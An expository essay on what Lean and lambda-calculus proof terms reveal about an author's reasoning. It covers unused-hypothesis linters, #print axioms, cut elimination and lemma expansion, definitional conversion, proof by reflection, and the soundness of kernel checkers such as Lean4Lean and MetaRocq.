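We can conclude less from the absence of a linter warning than from its presence. In *unused argument linter* (Gouëzel 2025), a reviewer of a contribution to Mathlib noticed that the proof plainly never used a hypothesis, hJ_card, which bounded the size of a set J. No linter had flagged it. Floris van Doorn traced the problem to the opening of the proof, which used a command for arguing "without loss of generality". Gouëzel had tried replacing that command with a case split that substituted the empty set for J, but still got no warning, because the substitution was also made in hJ_card and this counted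 as a use. When van Doorn wrote an opening that left the hypothesis alone, the warning appeared. Much as in (λy:b.M) h, the original proof passes the hypothesis along but never uses it.

A single hypothesis can also bundle several assumptions. A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element and inverses, while a monoid need not have inverses. In *checking a proof uses all its assumptions* (Agnew, 2022), a newcomer asked whether Lean could detect that a proof about groups never used inverses and so held for monoids. Eric Wieser replied that the ordinary linter could not, because the hypothesis "G is a group" is still used, "just not all of it". Alex Best had written a tool that searches for weaker structures that would suffice. Another user ran it on Mathlib, and the results led to several proposed changes to the library. Some of the suggestions were wrong, including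 one that replaced a hypothesis with a stronger one.

Unused steps inside a proof cause a similar problem. Lean users write "have" to prove an intermediate claim B and name it h. The resulting term has essentially the shape (λh:B.M) N, where N proves B. If h does not occur in M, then N was unnecessary, but any hypothesis that only N uses still occurs in the whole term. *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean development of statistical learning theory, includes instructions for the user's coding agent to clean up after exploratory proof search. The agent must delete unused "have" statements and rerun the test until no warnings remain, because a deletion can expose further unused statements and variables.

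Proofs written by language models often contain unused assumptions. *FormalMATH* (2025), a benchmark for models that write Lean proofs, lists redundant hypotheses as an error pattern and reports rates of 18% to 36% for five provers. In one of its examples, the proof moves hypotheses out of the context and immediately brings them back, which is clumsy but harmless. In *unused have linter* (Bailey, 2026), a user asked for a linter to tidy up the verbose proofs that language models write. One already existed, but its maintainers had disabled it. It checked the finished term, where it could not distinguish statements an author had written from those Lean's automation had generated, so it raised too many false alarms.

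### How Lean lists axioms

A theorem can also depend on axioms, which are constants with a type but no definition. They don't appear among the hypotheses, so Lean has a separate command, `#print axioms`, to list them. According to the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual, the command reports every axiom a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems.

The program searches the library, starting with the constants in the theorem's statement and proof. It looks up each constant's statement and its definition or proof, collects the constants in those, and continues until it finds no new ones. Lean's code documentation shows that the program keeps a list of the axioms it has found and a set of the constants it has visited, so it need not process any constant twice. Because the search follows every dependency, it also finds an unfinished proof many lemmas away, since Lean fills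 such gaps with an axiom called sorryAx, which can prove any statement.

Like a linter, the command reports what occurs in a proof. *Something like `#print dependencies my_theorem`?* (Colboubrani, 2025) shows its output for the theorem that multiplication of natural numbers is associative. The output lists propext, the axiom that equivalent propositions are equal. An ordinary proof by induction doesn't need this axiom, but the library's proof uses it somewhere.

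Batteries, an extended library for Lean, documents an even smaller example with two proofs of "1 = 1 or 1 ≠ 1". One applies a general theorem that x = y or x ≠ y, which rests on the axiom of choice, so choice appears on that proof's list of axioms. The other simplifies the statement directly and does not use choice. A companion command, #print dependents, traces the chain of theorems through which an axiom entered a proof.

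The list of axioms can therefore change even if the theorem doesn't, such as when someone rewrites the proof of a lemma deep in the library. The Lean manual suggests storing the expected list next to the theorem, so that Lean raises an error if an update adds an axiom.

An author can also move a dependency from the hypotheses to the axioms. Some theorems assume that a proposition is decidable, meaning that a procedure can determine whether it is true. If the proof uses this assumption but the statement doesn't, a linter described in *Linters for Unused Instances in Types* suggests removing it and reasoning classically instead. The theorem then has one fewer hypothesis, but its proof relies on the axiom of choice. Conversely, an unproved conjecture taken as a hypothesis doesn't appear in the list of axioms, so a reader has to check both the list and the theorem's statement.

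### Logics without weakening

Some systems don't allow unused assumptions. In Church's λI-calculus, λx.M is a term only if x occurs in M, so λx.λy.x is not a term. Relevance logics likewise reject a → b → a, because they require the assumptions of an implication to be used in proving its conclusion. Coquand's uniqueness result from the previous section applies to λI-terms. Reduction in this calculus never discards an input, so a free variable that occurs in a term still occurs in the term's normal form.

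Requiring every λ to use its variable doesn't rule out a proof of a → b → a if the system has pairs. The term λx:a.λy:b.fst ⟨x,y⟩, where fst takes the first component of a pair, uses both variables and still proves it. Relevance logicians block this proof by restricting the rule for "and", typically by requiring both components to depend on the same assumptions.

But these systems disallow many ordinary arguments, including the student's. Even in these systems, a hypothesis that occurs in a proof may not be necessary. For example, the λI-term λh:a → a.h proves (a → a) → (a → a) and uses its hypothesis h, but a → a is provable without any hypotheses.

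## Cuts and lemmas

Mathematicians usually prove a theorem by first proving lemmas, which they often use several times. A proof term may keep a lemma as a separate part, contain scattered copies of its proof, or contain none of that proof. This depends on how the system writes terms for cut, the rule for proving a lemma and then using it.

### The sequent calculus

Cut belongs to the sequent calculus, Gentzen's other style of formal proof. In place of the elimination rules of natural deduction, it has rules that act on the assumptions. Each connective therefore has a right rule, which introduces it to the right of ⊢, in the statement we are proving, and a left rule, which introduces it to the left, in an assumption. With terms attached, the rules for → and ∧ look like this. (The terms omit the types on λ, which make no difference here.)

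```
axiom       Γ, x:A ⊢ x : A

            Γ, x:A ⊢ M : B
→ right     ---------------------
            Γ ⊢ λx.M : A → B

            Γ ⊢ N : A    Γ, x:B ⊢ M : C
→ left      ------------------------------
            Γ, y:A → B ⊢ M[x := y N] : C

            Γ ⊢ M : A    Γ ⊢ N : B
∧ right     -------------------------
            Γ ⊢ ⟨M,N⟩ : A ∧ B

            Γ, x:A ⊢ M : C
∧ left      --------------------------------
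            Γ, y:A ∧ B ⊢ M[x := fst y] : C

            Γ ⊢ M : A    Γ, x:A ⊢ N : B
cut         -----------------------------
            Γ ⊢ N[x := M] : B
```

A second ∧ left rule uses B and snd in place of A and fst. The rules for → and cut follow Barendregt and Ghilezan's *Lambda terms for natural deduction, sequent calculus and cut elimination* (2000).

The left rules are easiest to understand from the bottom up. Suppose we want to prove C and have an assumption y : A → B. With the → left rule, we give a proof N of A, which gives us B, and then prove C with B as a further assumption x. In the finished term, x is replaced by y N, the proof of B. Cut works similarly. To prove C, we first prove a lemma A and then prove C with A as an assumption.

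In every rule except cut, each statement above the line also occurs below it, whole or as part of a larger statement. A derivation without cuts therefore contains only parts of the theorem and its assumptions, whereas a cut can introduce any lemma. Gentzen proved in 1935 that every theorem provable with cut is also provable without it, a result called cut elimination.

### A lemma that leaves no trace

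N[x := M] is an instruction to replace x by M throughout N. It is not a term, since the lambda calculus has no symbol for substitution. Whoever applies the rule carries out the replacement on paper, and only the result goes into the proof term.

In his reply to Eastlund, Wells called this effect "more insidious" than that of missing annotations. He gave two derivations of the same judgement. The first is a single axiom:

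```
x:t ⊢ x : t
```

The second reaches the same judgement through a cut on t:

```
x:t ⊢ x : t      x:t, y:t ⊢ y : t
-----------------------------------
x:t ⊢ y[y := x] : t
```

Replacing y by x in the term y gives x, so the last line is again x : t ⊢ x : t. We can use this line as the left premise of another cut, and so on, so for every n there is a derivation with n cuts whose term is x.

The rule treats useful lemmas the same way as these pointless cuts. The lemma's proof M appears wherever x occurs in N, as though the author had argued there directly, so if x occurs five times, the term contains five copies of M. If x does not occur in N, M disappears. For example, a derivation could prove Fermat's Last Theorem as a lemma and then prove a → a without using it, and its term would still be λx.x.

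The redex (λx.N) M proves the same statement and keeps the lemma's proof separate from the rest. It reduces in one step to N[x := M], so the cut rule amounts to performing that reduction before submitting the term. Barendregt and Ghilezan show that for any sequent derivation with term P, there is a natural deduction term that has a redex for each cut and each → left step and reduces to P. But P alone does not determine which redexes to restore.

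The redexes left in a term are an unreliable guide to the cuts in its derivation, because substitution creates a new redex only when M is a λ-abstraction and N applies x to an argument. Wells's derivations contain any number of cuts, but their terms contain no redex.

### The order of left rules

The left rules also substitute on paper, so derivations can share a term even without cuts. Suppose that we have assumptions x:a ∧ b and u:c ∧ d and want to prove a ∧ c. One derivation takes a out of the first assumption before it deals with the second:

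```
y:a, v:c ⊢ ⟨y,v⟩ : a ∧ c                       ∧ right
x:a ∧ b, v:c ⊢ ⟨fst x,v⟩ : a ∧ c               ∧ left
x:a ∧ b, u:c ∧ d ⊢ ⟨fst x,fst u⟩ : a ∧ c       ∧ left
```

Another does this in the opposite order:

```
y:a, v:c ⊢ ⟨y,v⟩ : a ∧ c                       ∧ right
y:a, u:c ∧ d ⊢ ⟨y,fst u⟩ : a ∧ c               ∧ left
x:a ∧ b, u:c ∧ d ⊢ ⟨fst x,fst u⟩ : a ∧ c       ∧ left
```

A proof term can also fail to record the order in which a left rule and a right rule were applied. In the context z:a, y:a → b, Barendregt and Ghilezan derive λx.y z : c → b in two ways. One derivation starts from a variable u of type b, replaces it by y z, and then adds λx. The other builds λx.u first and then replaces u by y z.

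They compare the two styles of proof to two grammars for the same language. The grammar of natural deduction allows only one way of building each term, while that of the sequent calculus is ambiguous and can allow several.

This matters for recovering an author's reasoning because the sequent calculus is closer to how people and programs look for proofs. They work backwards from the goal and forwards from the assumptions, and the left and right rules record when they switch. A term built by these rules doesn't preserve the order in which they were applied.

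### Which derivations share a term

The map from sequent derivations to lambda terms is therefore many-to-one. Zucker (in 1974), Pottinger (in 1977) and Mints (in 1996) studied which derivations coincide under it, some of them at considerable length. Barendregt and Ghilezan's account is compact because it concentrates on the terms, and it includes a short proof of cut elimination for implication:

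1. Take a sequent derivation of A, possibly with cuts, and attach terms to it. This gives a term P of type A.
2. P has the same type in natural deduction.
3. Reduce P to normal form, which does not change its type.
4. Build a cut-free sequent derivation for this normal form. A λ comes from the → right rule, and a variable applied to arguments comes from repeated use of → left.

The last step can usually be done in several ways, so translating even a cut-free derivation into a term and back may produce a different derivation.

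Murfet and Troiani turn the many-to-one map into an exact correspondence by changing what counts as a proof. They call a derivation tree a preproof, and define a proof as a class of equivalent preproofs. It would be easy to declare two preproofs equivalent whenever they have the same term, but that would only restate the problem. They instead give a list of rearrangements, each with its own logical justification, and prove that these generate the right relation. The list contains:

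- renaming assumptions and changing their order
- swapping independent steps, such as the two ∧ left steps above (though their system covers only implication)
- merging copies of an assumption in a different order, or leaving out a copy that the proof never uses
- applying an assumption y:p → q twice instead of applying it once and copying the result, or not applying it at all if the result is unused
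- replacing the axiom for p → q by a derivation that uses only the axioms for p and q
- the steps of cut elimination

Two preproofs are equivalent exactly when their terms agree up to beta-reduction and the identification of y with λx.y x. Murfet and Troiani learned after completing their work that Zucker had found a similar list for a calculus without explicit weakening or exchange. As far as they know, theirs is the first for Gentzen's calculus with all its structural rules.

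The correspondence is exact, but some of the rearrangements remove a lot. Suppose an author spends fifty pages proving p, applies y:p → q to obtain q, and then never uses q. The fourth item on the list allows us to delete all fifty pages. The last item treats a proof that uses a lemma as equivalent to one that repeats the lemma's proof wherever the lemma was used. Prawitz's criterion for the identity of proofs also equates the two. A mathematician who found the lemma might well object, and the expanded proof can be much longer.

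### How much longer proofs become without lemmas

Let the context contain x:a and f:a → a → a. We define ten proofs of a, each of which uses the previous one twice:

```
y₁ = f x x
y₂ = f y₁ y₁
...
y₁₀ = f y₉ y₉
```

Written this way, the ten steps contain ten occurrences of f and twenty of other variables. If we introduce y₁ to y₉ by cuts, substitution doubles the term at every step, so the term for y₁₀ contains 1,024 occurrences of x and 1,023 of f. Twenty steps would give 1,048,576 occurrences of x, and thirty more than a billion.

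A computer can avoid most of this growth by sharing repeated parts, as it can with the types in fully decorated terms. But it will share any repeated part, whether or not the author thought of it as a lemma. Sharing helps less with a general lemma, because the lemma may be applied to different objects, which produces copies that are not identical.

A standard example of such lemmas goes back to Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov, and Baaz and Hetzl (2011), in *On the non-confluence of cut-elimination*, present a version of it. We start with a property I of numbers and two axioms, I(0) and ∀z. I(z) → I(z + 1), and want to prove I(65,536). A cut-free proof has to use the second axiom at least 65,536 times. With cuts, we can prove the following lemma for one k after another:

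```
C(k) :   ∀z. I(z) → I(z + 2ᵏ)
```

C(0) is the second axiom. We prove C(k + 1) by applying C(k) twice, first at z and then at z + 2ᵏ. After sixteen rounds we have C(16), and setting z to 0 gives I(65,536).

We can then apply the same idea to the step from C(k) to C(k + 1). We prove a lemma that takes one such step, use it to prove a lemma that takes two, then four, and so on, instead of repeating the step sixteen times. Each further level of lemmas raises two to the power of the number reached at the level before, so the proofs reach 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then 2 to the power 65,536, which has nearly 20,000 digits. The number of steps in the proofs with cuts grows only polynomially with the number of levels, while every cut-free proof has at least as many steps as the number it reaches.

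In the logic of implication alone, some of the growth comes from requiring the cut-free proof to be the normal form of the original. No tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the work of computing that normal form. According to Barendregt and Ghilezan, Hudelmaier found a procedure with such a bound in 1992, but its output need not be a reduced form of the original term. A reader may therefore learn even less about the author's original argument from the shorter cut-free proof.

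*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 460,000 definitions, lemmas, theorems and other elements of the Lean library Mathlib. It calculates how many primitive symbols each would contain if every reference were repeatedly replaced by the text it refers to, until only Lean's core notions remained. The largest, a theorem in algebraic geometry, would contain about 10^104 symbols. The expanded length roughly doubles with each layer of references, and there are about 300 layers. But the source text of a typical element stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at almost any depth.

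These numbers overstate what lemmas alone save, because the expansion also includes definitions and statements. But no computer could store a text with 10^104 symbols, so a large library has to refer to its lemmas by name. *Lean Census* (2026) applies a variant of this measure to AI-generated Lean libraries, compares them with Mathlib, and looks at lemmas that the AI systems did not factor out.

### Writing substitution into the term

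The simplest repair is to make substitution a part of the language. We add a new kind of term, N⟨x := M⟩, and leave it standing instead of carrying it out. The cut in Wells's example then has the term y⟨y := x⟩, which is different from x, and a second cut adds a second substitution. The two derivations of λx.y z also receive different terms:

```
λx.(u⟨u := y z⟩)
(λx.u)⟨u := y z⟩
```

In the first derivation, the author assumed c before using y, so the substitution is inside the λ. Hugo Herbelin pointed out in 1995 that sequent derivations correspond one-to-one to typed terms with explicit substitutions. Barendregt and Ghilezan conclude that different derivations yield the same term only because the substitutions are performed. Wells noted that newer presentations of the cut rule often use explicit substitution for this reason.

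The terms still need types. In y⟨x := λz.z⟩, the type of z is as open as it was in (λx.y)(λz.z).

Pierre-Louis Curien and Herbelin later designed a term language for classical sequent calculus in which a cut has the form ⟨v | e⟩, where v is a proof of some statement and e describes how the rest of the argument uses it. Such languages record the order of steps, which ordinary lambda terms leave out, but the recorded derivation may still differ from what the author did.

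Programmers know a similar device as the let-expression, written let x := M; N in Lean. It gives M a name for use inside N. Without dependent types, it does the same job as the redex (λx.N) M. With them, there is a difference, which Aniva (2024), in *Dependent and non-dependent `Expr.letE`*, illustrates with an example from Lean's documentation:

```
let n : Nat := 2; fun (a : Array Nat n) (b : Array Nat 2) => a = b
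```

Array Nat n is the type of arrays of n natural numbers. The comparison a = b makes sense only if a and b have the same type, and they do, because the let-expression sets n to 2. If we rewrite the expression as a function of n applied to 2, Lean rejects it, because the function would have to make sense for every n. A let-expression is called non-dependent if this rewriting works. Most lemmas are non-dependent, because the rest of a proof normally uses only the fact that the lemma holds, not the details of its proof.

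### Lemmas in a Lean term

Lean's command for an intermediate claim, "have", produces a non-dependent let-expression. Before version 4.22, Lean encoded this expression with a function called letFun, which took the lemma's proof and the rest of the argument as inputs. The Lean 4.22 release notes (2025) describe a new encoding, in which "have" and "let" share one kind of node, called letE. If an author writes "have h : B := N", the node contains the name h, the statement B, the proof N, the rest of the argument and a flag marking the expression as non-dependent.

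This encoding reaches the kernel because, as Lean's documentation explains, the kernel uses the same data structure for expressions as the elaborator, the program that turns the user's text into a term. But the kernel does not verify that the flag is correct, so its acceptance certifies the proof inside a "have" but not the flag. The flag is also weak evidence of what the author typed, because Lean now automatically converts "let" to "have" wherever it can in theorem statements and the bodies of non-recursive definitions, unless the user disables this.

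By contrast, when a proof cites a separate lemma, the term contains a const node with the lemma's name, and the lemma's own proof stays in the library. Aksenov and colleagues give the example of a lemma that derives B from A ∧ B. Its proof is a function that takes a proof h of A ∧ B and returns And.right h, where And.right is the rule for taking the second component. The name And.right appears in the finished term, so a reader can see that the proof used this rule.

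The next table compares what remains of a lemma in four common cases. The command `haveI` is a variant of `have` that substitutes the proof immediately, much like the cut rule on paper. The command `simp` simplifies a goal with lemmas that Lean selects.

| What the author writes | What the term contains |
|---|---|
| a separate lemma, cited by name | the lemma's name |
| have h : B := N | h, B and N in a letE node |
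| haveI h : B := N | a copy of N wherever the proof uses h |
| simp | names of lemmas that simp used |

The last row shows that a named lemma need not have been the author's idea. Aksenov and colleagues found that simp and the rewriting command rw expand into so many references that they distort a count of how much each proof cites, so the researchers measured the length of the source text instead. Lean also generates some library elements, which have no human-written source.

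An unused "have" stays in the Lean term with its whole proof, even though a cut performed on paper would have erased it. This makes a Lean term more informative than a sequent calculus term for reconstructing an argument. The term still omits any lemma the author proved while exploring and then deleted.

### Classical proofs with many cut-free forms

In the simply typed calculus, a term has only one normal form, so a proof with lemmas at least determines its expanded version. This can fail in classical logic. Gentzen's classical sequent calculus allows several statements to the right of ⊢, and a judgement Γ ⊢ Δ means that if everything in Γ holds, then at least one statement in Δ does. Suppose we have two unrelated proofs, P and Q, of Γ ⊢ Δ. Weakening can add a statement A on either side:

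```
P proves Γ ⊢ Δ              Q proves Γ ⊢ Δ
---------------- weakening  ---------------- weakening
Γ ⊢ Δ, A                    Γ, A ⊢ Δ
-------------------------------------------- cut
Γ ⊢ Δ
```

We can eliminate the cut either by keeping Q and discarding P, because Q never uses A, or by keeping P and discarding Q, because P never proves A. The two choices lead to different proofs, and there is no rule for choosing between them.

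Baaz and Hetzl find this example unconvincing because no mathematician would introduce a statement A that is neither proved nor used. They therefore consider only proofs without weakening and construct a sequence of them in which the same conflict occurs on an enormous scale.

Baaz and Hetzl's theorems concern expressions built from given symbols, for example a constant c and a function g with two inputs. The depth of c is 0, and the depth of g(s,t) is one more than the larger of the depths of s and t. The nth theorem is that there is an expression whose depth is a tower of n twos, and the theorem has a proof whose length is polynomial in n. The proof uses lemmas like those for I(65,536), so it shows that an expression exists without writing one down. Eliminating the cuts produces a particular expression as a witness. Baaz and Hetzl prove that every expression of the required depth can be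 that witness, depending on the order in which we reduce the cuts.

For n = 2, the required depth is 4, and c and g already give 651 possible witnesses. For n = 3, the depth is 16, and the number of witnesses has more than 11,000 digits. There are so many because the proof doesn't specify which symbol to use at each stage, and the choice can differ between the copies of the lemmas that cut elimination makes.

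This conflict doesn't arise in Lean, where classical reasoning rests on axioms that have no definition. Reduction stops when it depends on the value of such an axiom, so a classical proof that something exists may not yield a witness.

The normal forms in Baaz and Hetzl's example differ in their pattern of propositional reasoning as well as in their witnesses. Baaz and Hetzl conclude that a classical proof has no unique constructive content, and that what we extract from it depends on the method we choose. They built the sequence to maximize this effect, but expect a weaker form of it in ordinary mathematical proofs.

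## Steps the checker supplies itself

In the simply typed calculus, two types are equal only if they are the same expression. Lean and Rocq use dependent type theories, in which a type can contain a number, like Array Nat n in the previous section. Array Nat (2 + 2) and Array Nat 4 are different expressions, but an array with 2 + 2 entries ought to be acceptable wherever a function asks for one with 4. The conversion rule allows this:

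```
              Γ ⊢ M : A    A ≡ B
conversion    --------------------      (B a type in Γ)
              Γ ⊢ M : B
```

A ≡ B means that A and B are definitionally equal. Roughly, they become the same expression once we carry out the computations in them. These computations include beta-reduction, replacing a name with its definition, and applying the equations of a recursive function.

The conversion rule has the same term M above and below the line, so a term doesn't show where or how often its derivation used the rule. A derivation can convert A to B and back any number of times without changing M.

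The checker has to find the conversions itself. To check an application M N, it compares the type of N with the input type of M. If these are different expressions, it has to compute whether they are definitionally equal.

### Two plus two

Type theories usually build the natural numbers from 0 and a successor function succ, so that 2 is succ (succ 0). Addition has two equations:

```
a + 0        ≡  a
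a + succ n   ≡  succ (a + n)
```

For any x, the term refl x proves x = x. To prove 2 + 2 = 4, we can submit refl 4, although the type of this term is 4 = 4. The checker compares the two statements and finds that they differ only on the left, where one has 2 + 2 and the other has 4. It then unfolds the addition:

```
2 + succ (succ 0)   →   succ (2 + succ 0)        second equation
                    →   succ (succ (2 + 0))      second equation
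                    →   succ (succ 2)            first equation
```

The last line is 4, so the derivation ends like this:

```
⊢ refl 4 : 4 = 4
(4 = 4) ≡ (2 + 2 = 4)         by the three steps above
⊢ refl 4 : 2 + 2 = 4          conversion
```

None of the three steps appears in refl 4. The same term also proves 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 × 2 = 4. In a system without the conversion rule, the author would have to cite the equations for addition as axioms and apply them one at a time, so the term would contain all three steps.

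How much the checker supplies depends on details of the definitions. The statement n + 0 = n has the proof refl n because it is an instance of the first equation defining addition. That proof fails for 0 + n = n, because addition computes by taking apart its second input, which here is an unknown n. The author has to prove this statement by induction, and the term contains the induction. If the library had defined addition by taking apart the first input instead, 0 + n = n would have the proof refl n, and n + 0 = n would need induction.

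### How Lean looks for a conversion

Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents a checker for Lean, written in Lean, that closely follows the official C++ kernel. The result of the checker's equality test reveals little about the steps that produced it. The test first looks for shortcuts, such as whether the two expressions are the same object in memory or have already been found equal. Otherwise it reduces both sides a little, compares their parts, unfolds a definition if necessary, and tries again.

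Suppose that fact is the factorial function and the checker has to compare fact 20 with fact (10 + 10). It could compute both factorials and find that they match. But since both expressions apply the same function, it first compares the inputs, finds that 10 + 10 equals 20, and stops. The author may have calculated the factorials or may have reasoned that equal inputs give equal outputs. Either way, the author can submit the same term, and the author's method doesn't affect which method the checker uses.

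### Proof by reflection

Authors can use conversion to make the checker do most of a proof. We write a program that decides some question and prove once and for all that its positive answers are correct. The proof of any particular case is then very short. For prime numbers, the program and its correctness theorem could have these types:

```
isPrime : Nat → Bool
sound   : ∀n. isPrime n = true → Prime n
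```

The following term proves that 7,919 is prime:

```
sound 7919 (refl true)
```

The function `sound` takes a proof of `isPrime 7919 = true`. The argument given is `refl true`, which proves `true = true`, so the checker has to evaluate `isPrime 7919`. If `isPrime` tries every divisor from 2 to n − 1, this takes 7,917 divisions. This technique is called proof by reflection. The term shows which test the proof relies on but doesn't include the divisions. The author didn't have to run the test before submitting the term, since she could have found 7,919 in a table of primes.

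The Coq proof of the four-colour theorem relies on proof by reflection. In the Lean Zulip discussion *What is the subject reduction debate?*, Rute (2022) tentatively described the proof as one giant check of definitional equality. He thought that Coq users expect the kernel to run the programs in such proofs, whereas Lean users try this when convenient and use another method if it is too slow. Carneiro also calls proofs by reflection comparatively rare in Lean, partly because Lean's kernel doesn't run them very efficiently.

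One can also use reflection to prove that a derivation exists without writing it out. *Type Safety via Hoare Logic with Separation and Pure Types* (2026) formalises in Lean a type system for programs and a checker for it, checkExpr. It proves that if checkExpr succeeds on a program, the program has a typing derivation. Lean's kernel can then run checkExpr on a particular program to establish that it has a derivation.

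Whether such a short proof succeeds depends on what the kernel can compute. The Lean 4.33.0 release notes (2026) include a proof that a loop adding the numbers from 0 to 7 gives 28. The proof is the single command `decide`, which runs a decision procedure for the statement. It failed in earlier versions because the library did not let the kernel unfold the loop, but the same text now works.

### Built-in arithmetic and compiled code

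With the two equations above, computing a + b takes b + 1 steps, so 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 takes 1,000,001. Lean's kernel avoids this by storing numbers in binary and using built-in routines for 15 functions on natural numbers, including addition, multiplication and division. If both inputs of an addition reduce to explicit numbers, the kernel adds them the way an ordinary program would.

The built-in result must agree with the one the equations would give. When a library defines the function Nat.add, Carneiro's Lean4Lean tests whether the definition satisfies the two equations. If it does, a proof by induction shows that the built-in routine gives the right sum for every pair of numbers. The official kernel omits the test and relies on users not to replace the standard definition.

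The kernel therefore adds 10³⁰ to 10³⁰ without deriving the sum from the equations. That derivation would take more than 10³⁰ steps, which no computer could perform. We know from the theorem about the routine that the derivation exists.

Lean also has a feature called reduceBool, which compiles a definition to bytecode, runs it and gives the kernel the result, true or false. This can be much faster than ordinary reduction, but it gives a weaker guarantee that a derivation exists. The compiled code can call functions written in C, and Lean lets a user give a function an implementation that differs from its definition. If the compiled code returns a different result from the definition, the kernel may accept a statement that has no derivation. Carneiro calls the feature "unsound by design" and left it out of Lean4Lean, and Mathlib doesn't use it.

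Rocq has two fast built-in methods for testing conversion, a virtual machine and compilation to native code. *MetaRocq* (Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues, 2025) lists both as part of the code that a Rocq user has to trust. Rocq 9.2.0 restored native compilation for systems built with the current generation of the OCaml compiler, but only on some x86 processors (Rocq Prover, 2026).

### Proof irrelevance

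Lean has one kind of definitional equality that does not come from computation. Any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal:

```
                    Γ ⊢ p : Prop    Γ ⊢ h : p    Γ ⊢ k : p
proof irrelevance   -----------------------------------------
                    Γ ⊢ h ≡ k : p
```

Prop is the type of propositions. The rule doesn't apply to data, so 2 and 3 remain different although both have type Nat.

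Suppose a function inverse takes a number x and a proof that x is not zero. One author writes inverse x h, where h is a one-line proof, and another writes inverse x k, where k is fifty pages long. Mathematicians would consider these the same number. In Lean, the term refl (inverse x h) proves that they are equal. The checker works out which propositions h and k prove and confirms that these are definitionally equal. It then accepts the two proofs as equal, even if no sequence of reductions leads from one to the other.

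Rocq's ordinary propositions do not follow this rule, but Rocq has a separate type of strict propositions, SProp, that do.

Abel and Coquand found that in theories like Lean's, which combine proof irrelevance with certain other features, some proofs can be reduced forever. Carneiro shows that an ordinary-looking equation between numbers can make the kernel's equality test loop in the same way. Lean4Lean therefore limits its main functions to 1,000 nested calls, which is enough to check all of Mathlib.

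### Extensional type theory

Lean does not treat every provable equation as a definitional equality. For variables n and m, we can prove n + m = m + n by induction, but neither side computes to the other. To use a value v of type Array Nat (n + m) as an element of Array Nat (m + n), the author must apply a function that takes the proof and converts v to the new type, so the proof appears in the term.

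Extensional type theory has a stronger rule, called equality reflection, which is unrelated to proof by reflection:

```
Γ ⊢ P : a = b
---------------
Γ ⊢ a ≡ b
```

P disappears below the line. In this theory v itself has type Array Nat (m + n), and the term doesn't mention the proof.

A harder equation shows what this does to a checker. Let g n be 0 if 2n + 4 is the sum of two primes, and 1 otherwise. A program can compute g for any given n by trying all pairs of primes. Now consider this judgement:

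```
⊢ λn:Nat. refl 0 : ∀n. g n = 0
```

The equation g n = 0 holds for every n exactly when every even number from 4 onwards is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. Lean rejects the term because g n does not compute to 0 when n is unknown. In extensional type theory, if someone finds a proof of the conjecture, equality reflection makes g n and 0 definitionally equal, and the term is correct. A checker that received only the term and the statement would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture itself. Since the equation could be any statement of this kind, type checking in extensional type theory is undecidable. Nuprl, a proof assistant based on such a theory, keeps the tree of rule applications in addition to the term.

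*Coq without Type Casts* studies a compromise called CoqMT, which adds to definitional equality only the equations of a theory that an algorithm can decide. If we choose linear arithmetic, the checker can verify n + m = m + n itself, so the term needs no proof of it to change the type of v. Goldbach's conjecture lies outside linear arithmetic, so a proof of it would still have to appear in the term.

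### When the equality test is incomplete

Lean's definitional equality is itself undecidable if we take the typing rules literally. In the discussion that Rute started, Carneiro distinguished between this ideal equality and the algorithmic equality that Lean implements, which is decidable but misses some cases. He gave an example in Lean 3 that uses a function my_rec, whose value is always 1. It takes an input x, which can be of any type, and a proof h about x. Its definition is by recursion on h, so the kernel can compute it only if h is in a particular form. Another function, inv, takes a proof and puts it into this form. The algorithm then gives the following answers:

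```
my_rec x (inv h)  ≡  1                      accepted
my_rec x (inv h)  ≡  my_rec x h             accepted
my_rec x h        ≡  1                      rejected
```

The second answer is correct because h and inv h prove the same proposition. The third line follows from the first two, but the algorithm doesn't find the intermediate expression.

The author can provide it. In the term below, id A is the identity function on A, which returns its input unchanged, and rfl is Lean's short form of refl:

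```
id (my_rec x h = 1) (id (my_rec x (inv h) = 1) rfl)
```

Lean accepts this because each id divides the conversion into steps that the algorithm can handle. The term therefore does preserve part of the conversion here. Carneiro mentions that dsimp and change, two Lean commands for changing a goal, leave an id in the term for this reason. Authors also need intermediate steps when an equality is merely too slow to check. Carneiro says it is easy to find expressions for which checking x ≡ y and y ≡ z takes little time but checking x ≡ z takes very long.

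A rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance because the term may be wrong, or the equality test may have missed a valid conversion or reached a limit. Before version 4.33.0, one of Lean's limits depended on the memory available for nested function calls. According to the release notes, this limit varied between platforms and between builds of Lean, so a rejection on one computer might not recur on another. Lean now uses a fixed limit that the user can raise.

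Incompleteness does not weaken an acceptance, as long as every equality that the algorithm confirms really holds.

### What a correct checker's acceptance implies

If a correct checker accepts M as a proof of A in the context Γ, then there is a derivation of Γ ⊢ M : A. This property is called soundness. It doesn't identify the derivation, and the checker need not have constructed one. The converse, called completeness, is that the checker accepts M whenever such a derivation exists.

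Carneiro (2025) wants to prove that if his Lean4Lean checker reports type τ for the expression e, then ⊢ ⟦e⟧ : ⟦τ⟧. The double brackets denote a translation from the kernel's data structures, which include binary numbers and other conveniences, into the simpler expressions of the formal theory.

MetaRocq is a similar project for Rocq, written in Rocq. Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2024), in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, describe its checker and prove it both sound and complete. The two projects have made different choices about what to do first:

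| | Lean4Lean | MetaRocq |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | main functions proved, for a fixed environment | proved |
| Completeness | fails for Lean's algorithm | proved |
| Outside the proofs | inductive types, projections, adding declarations | modules, template polymorphism, η-conversion |
| Unproved assumptions | unique typing and related conjectures | normalisation, properties of the guard condition |
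| Library it can check | all of Mathlib | not yet Rocq's standard library |

Carneiro began with a checker that handles all of Lean. It takes about 59 minutes to check Mathlib and the libraries it depends on, while the C++ kernel takes 45. He then started proving the checker's functions correct. The proofs cover the function that computes a term's type, the equality test and the two functions that reduce expressions. They do not yet cover inductive types, which include the natural numbers and lists, or the function that adds a new definition or theorem to the library. Carneiro considers this last gap the most significant, because nobody can use the kernel without that function.

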